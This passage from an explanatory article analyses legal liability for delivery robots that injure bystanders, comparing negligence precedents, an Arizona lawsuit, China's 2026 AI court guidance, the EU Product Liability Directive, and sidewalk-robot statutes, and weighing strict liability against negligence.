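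There is good reason to count parental fault, since parents, unlike robots, can hold a toddler's hand. But it should weigh less where the danger came from something the company knew and the parent didn't. The parents in Busan could see what a trampoline does and who was on it, whereas a parent in a restaurant can't know that a tray robot will turn at the next table or fail to detect someone below its sensors.

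### Which bystanders a company has to expect

Negligence law generally protects people a careful company would have foreseen, whether or not they are its customers. In *Haley v London Electricity Board* (1964), workers had dug a trench in a London sidewalk and laid a long-handled tool across the approach as a barrier. A blind man's cane passed over it, and he fell and lost most of his hearing. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a barrier adequate only for people who could see was insufficient, because about one person in 500 was blind and many of them walked alone. A robot maker that designs only for pedestrians who can see and sidestep would face the same argument.

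Foreseeable behavior includes mischief. In *Jolley v Sutton* (2000), the House of Lords held a local council liable after a rotten boat it had left lying on its land fell on a 14-year-old who had jacked it up to repair it. It was enough that the council could foresee children meddling with an abandoned boat and that they might get hurt, even if it could not foresee them using a jack. The same reasoning would apply to a child who climbs on a parked robot.

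Product liability came to cover bystanders later, because it grew out of the relationship between seller and buyer. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a part came loose under a new car, which swerved into another car. The California Supreme Court allowed the people in the other car to sue the manufacturer without proving negligence. It reasoned that bystanders deserve at least as much protection as buyers because bystanders, unlike buyers, cannot inspect the product or choose a different brand.

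A company that can foresee bystanders has to take reasonable precautions, but it doesn't have to prevent every injury. Courts consider what the precautions would have cost. Haley's case was easy in this respect because the board could have used a light fence. A robot that stops for anyone who might run is much more expensive, and courts have hardly begun to decide how much of that expense is reasonable.

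### The Arizona lawsuit

A Starship robot knocked down a 73-year-old parking employee at Arizona State University in September 2023, and she has since sued the company in Maricopa County Superior Court. Her suit alleges that Starship failed to operate the robot safely (KYMA, *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries*, 2026) and that she suffered "severe and permanent injuries" (Weiss, *Delivery robot disaster*, 2026).

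The most serious alleged injury is a spinal fracture. The police report did not record it, but the suit says doctors diagnosed it later. Starship could argue that something else caused the fracture, or that a younger woman would not have had one. The second argument would probably fail because, under the eggshell skull rule, American courts generally make a careless defendant pay for the whole injury even if the victim was unusually fragile. An operator found careless may therefore owe more if the person its robot injures is frail.

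The plaintiff has better evidence than most. Two security cameras filmed the collision, and KYMA reports that Starship gave the police video from the robot. The footage may not show why the robot reversed, but under US civil procedure she can demand Starship's internal records before trial. Those could show whether software or a remote operator was in control. A software fault would support a claim that the robot was defective, while an operator's mistake would support a claim of negligence.

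In July 2026 the press described the suit as new, and the case had not gone beyond allegations. Arizona generally allows two years to sue over a personal injury, so if the plaintiff first filed in 2026, she would need a legal reason why the claim is not too late. She was at work when the robot hit her, so unlike a passerby, she could seek workers' compensation without proving anyone's fault.

Another American case shows that several companies can be involved with one robot. A delivery robot hit Conor Shannon, a cyclist in Jersey City, who broke a shoulder and injured his head, according to News 12's *New Jersey cyclist sues after delivery robot 'hit-and-run'* (2026). Although that headline is from May, Cortright (2026) wrote in July, in *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*, that a New Jersey cyclist, apparently the same man, was still planning to sue both Uber and an autonomous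 vehicle company. An injured person may have to work out whether the delivery app, the robot's operator or its manufacturer was responsible before making a claim.

### China's court guidance on AI

On September 7, 2026, China's highest court issued 24 articles of guidance on disputes involving AI. This policy document guides courts in applying existing law and creates no new law, as Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, but it carries considerable authority in practice.

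Under Article 3 of the Supreme People's Court's *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026), an injured person has to show that the defendant was careless, unless a law says otherwise. Judges applying the document should consider where the AI was used, how autonomous and transparent it was, what risks it posed, what its developers and providers did to prevent harm, what was technically possible, and how far the user could foresee and control the harm.

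Robots largely fall under an exception to this default. Article 9 makes the producers and sellers of a defective AI product liable under product liability law, which in China does not require the producer to be at fault. Sun Haoliang (2026), in *规则转译：人工智能纠纷的司法适配逻辑*, explains the distinction by pointing out that an AI product with a body, such as a self-driving car, can physically injure people, unlike text or images from a chatbot. Courts should judge whether such a product is defective by its nature and purpose, its ability to learn and how much control its user has.

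A delivery robot's maker would therefore face strict liability for a defect, while the liability of the restaurant that runs it would still depend on whether it took reasonable care. A bystander has no control over the robot, so the last of these factors should favor the bystander, although the guidance mentions only users.

The rules on evidence may matter more to an injured family. Under Article 17, people who can't collect evidence themselves for objective reasons can ask the court to obtain it, and the court can also act on its own initiative if necessary. If a company that controls electronic data refuses without good reason to hand it over, Sun writes, the court may presume that the other side's claim about the data is true. For road accidents, judges can order makers, sellers and operators of automated cars to provide complete driving event records, according to 每经网's *最高法明确智能驾驶汽车致损责任承担规则*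 (2026). Article 17 covers sidewalk robots, though the passage on driving records doesn't name them.

A court cannot order a company to disclose data that was never kept, such as sensor records that a robot overwrites every night. Zheng Fei has called for rules on keeping accident data, and for courts to consider shifting the burden of proof when companies hold most of the evidence.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

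Directive 2024/2853 replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules. It covers products that a company places on the market or puts into service after December 9, 2026. Including products put into service matters for delivery robots, because a company that builds and runs its own robots may never sell one. Older robots stay under the 1985 rules, which would therefore apply to any product claim over the robot that ran a red light in Tallinn in October 2026, regardless of when the trial takes place.

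The directive counts software as a product, whether it is installed in the robot or downloaded later. Under the old rules, a maker could escape liability by proving that the defect did not exist when the product went on sale. That defense no longer applies if the defect came from an update under the maker's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. If a new software version makes a robot slower to recognize people lying down, the maker is responsible for that version.

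Under the directive, anyone who is injured can claim, so a bystander doesn't need to have a contract or to have ordered anything. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court has to consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, and the directive's introduction gives children's behavior as an example of misuse that a maker may have to expect. Another listed factor is the special needs of the product's users, but it covers only the group the maker intended the product for. A toddler beside a delivery robot is outside that group, so the toddler's claim has to rest on the directive's more general wording.

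The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive makes this easier. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, and it presumes a defect if the company doesn't comply. It also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the injury, or if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, such as the Machinery Regulation's requirement to detect people. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, showing that a defect was likely can be enough. The company can rebut each presumption.

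Suppose a robot covered by the directive reversed into a pedestrian for no visible reason, as in Arizona. The pedestrian could use the video to argue that the robot had obviously malfunctioned. The company would then have to use its logs to explain the movement, or lose the case. The presumption would help much less if a child ran into a robot that was braking normally, because the child's parents could not point to an obvious malfunction.

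A third person's carelessness does not reduce what the maker owes, though the maker may be able to recover part of it from that person under national law. Read literally, this rule applies even when the careless person is the child's parent. If a child like the one in Chaozhou sued the maker in the EU, the child could therefore receive full compensation, provided that the robot was defective.

Member states have until December 9 to write the directive into national law. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. National courts still have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the person may have a claim against the state for the delay.

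The directive also doesn't cover an operator who carelessly runs a robot that isn't defective. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 that would have made fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Claims against operators therefore still depend on each country's rules.

### Laws for sidewalk robots

Laws that allow robots onto sidewalks set limits that a court can use to judge an operator's conduct. The table compares the laws of two American states with Japan's.

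| | Pennsylvania, 2020 law | Washington State, 2019 law | Japan, rules since April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Counts as a pedestrian | Separate category, must yield to pedestrians | Counts as a pedestrian, but must yield to people on foot |
| Size limit | 550 pounds (249 kg) without cargo | 120 pounds (54 kg) without cargo | 120 cm long, 70 cm wide and 120 cm high |
| Top speed on sidewalks | 12 mph (19 km/h) | 6 mph (10 km/h) | 6 km/h |
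| Minimum insurance | $100,000 | $100,000 | None in the Road Traffic Act |

A robot at Pennsylvania's limits has about 18 times the kinetic energy of one at Washington's, yet the minimum insurance is the same. Pennsylvania's limit of 12 miles an hour (5.4 meters per second) is also much faster than any speed in the EPFL crash tests. An operator can be negligent even when the robot stays within its legal limits, because courts generally treat such limits as a minimum standard of care. For example, running a robot at 12 miles an hour outside a kindergarten may be reckless even if that speed is lawful.

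Classifying a robot as a pedestrian mainly determines where it may travel and which signals it follows. It doesn't give the robot a pedestrian's legal defenses, and the company behind it is still responsible for its movements.

An insurance minimum of $100,000 would cover little of the cost of a serious injury. Florida law requires that amount for all of a company's robots combined. If a single accident hurt nine people, as the one in Tallinn may have, the minimum would come to about $11,000 each, and any further compensation would depend on the company's own money. Attorney Josh Kolsrud told KYMA that Arizona law requires at least $100,000 of insurance for each robot and also requires a human to monitor it remotely.

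Japan relies more on low speed and advance notice. Before starting, the operator notifies the prefecture's public safety commission of where the robots will run. Injured people rely on ordinary liability law, which Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (2026) has tried to clarify for AI in a guide to civil liability.

San Francisco went further in 2017 and adopted a permit scheme for testing. It limited robots to 3 miles an hour, each company to three robots and the city to nine, and required a person to stay within 30 feet of each robot. An attendant can help someone who has fallen and give the police a name, which addresses some of the problems that followed the Tallinn accident. The scheme also made commercial delivery nearly pointless, since a company had to pay someone to walk near each robot.

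Washington State requires operators to report injuries to local police within 48 hours. A Philadelphia woman hit by a delivery robot had trouble finding anyone who would take her report. Pennsylvania's consumer protection bureau called her case "a first" and sent her to the city's parking authority, which regulates Uber and Lyft but not robots. The city's information line suggested filing a police report to get the video, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. The state transportation department said hers was the first such incident officially reported under the 2020 law, but others may have gone unreported because reporting was so difficult.

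### Strict liability or negligence

Lawmakers can make an operator pay whenever its robot injures a bystander, or only when it was careless. American courts often define carelessness by comparing costs. Under a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden B is less than the probability P of the harm it would prevent times the size L of the loss:

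B < P × L

Suppose each robot in a fleet of 3,000 has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of causing a $100,000 injury. The fleet would cause three injuries a year on average, at an expected cost of $100 per robot. A soft cover that halves the risk would save $50 per robot a year, so a company that doesn't fit one is negligent if the cover costs $30 per robot a year, but not if it costs $80.

Strict liability wouldn't change either decision. A company that has to pay for every injury would still buy the $30 cover, and it would still decline the $80 one because paying for the injuries is cheaper. With the $30 cover fitted, 1.5 injuries a year still occur. Under negligence the injured people bear the resulting $150,000 themselves, while under strict liability the company pays it. At ten deliveries a day, that is about 1.4 cents per delivery.

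Strict liability can still make the public safer, because it affects how much a company uses its robots as well as how carefully. The economist Steven Shavell made this argument in 1980. Courts examine whether a robot braked properly, but they rarely consider whether a trip past a school was worth making. A company that must pay for every injury has a reason to consider both.

The company also has more ways to prevent an injury than anyone near the robot. It chooses the robot's speed, bumper, route and hours, while a toddler won't act differently because of a legal rule. A strict liability rule can still reduce or refuse compensation for people who deliberately cause their own injury, such as an adult who breaks a toe kicking a robot.

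Supporters of a negligence rule worry mostly about innovation. Zhao reports that the Chinese court chose fault as its default to avoid imposing too much liability while the industry is young. Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua University, similarly argues in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判"标尺"！* (2026) that liability won't dampen companies' enthusiasm for developing AI if they don't have to pay when they aren't at fault. But according to 人民法院报's *技术不是"免责牌"，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), the court's adjudication committee also wanted to restrain AI companies' drive for profit and make them take more responsibility for safety.

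The innovation argument is weaker for sidewalk robots than for AI in general. If injuries are as rare as operators suggest, paying for all of them adds little to the price of a delivery, as in the example above. The cost would stop deployment only if the robots were injuring many people or injuring them badly. The argument is stronger for a small restaurant that leases one robot and could face a large claim, although insurance can spread that risk.

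A fairer objection is that robots may replace something more dangerous. Where moped couriers are liable only when careless, strict liability for robots alone could keep the mopeds on the street. That is an argument for applying the same rule to both, and Germany already makes the keepers of most motor vehicles strictly liable.

Proving negligence also requires finding out what went wrong, and the company holds the logs. Strict liability for defects only partly removes this difficulty, since the injured person still has to show a defect. Making the operator pay for any injury its moving robot caused would remove most of it, because an injured child's family would need to prove only that the robot hit the child and that the blow or the fall caused the injury.

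Lawmakers who don't want to go that far could keep the fault standard but reverse the burden of proof. The operator would pay unless it could show from its own records that it had taken reasonable care. A careful company with good logs would lose little, but one that had deleted its logs or never kept any would usually have to pay.
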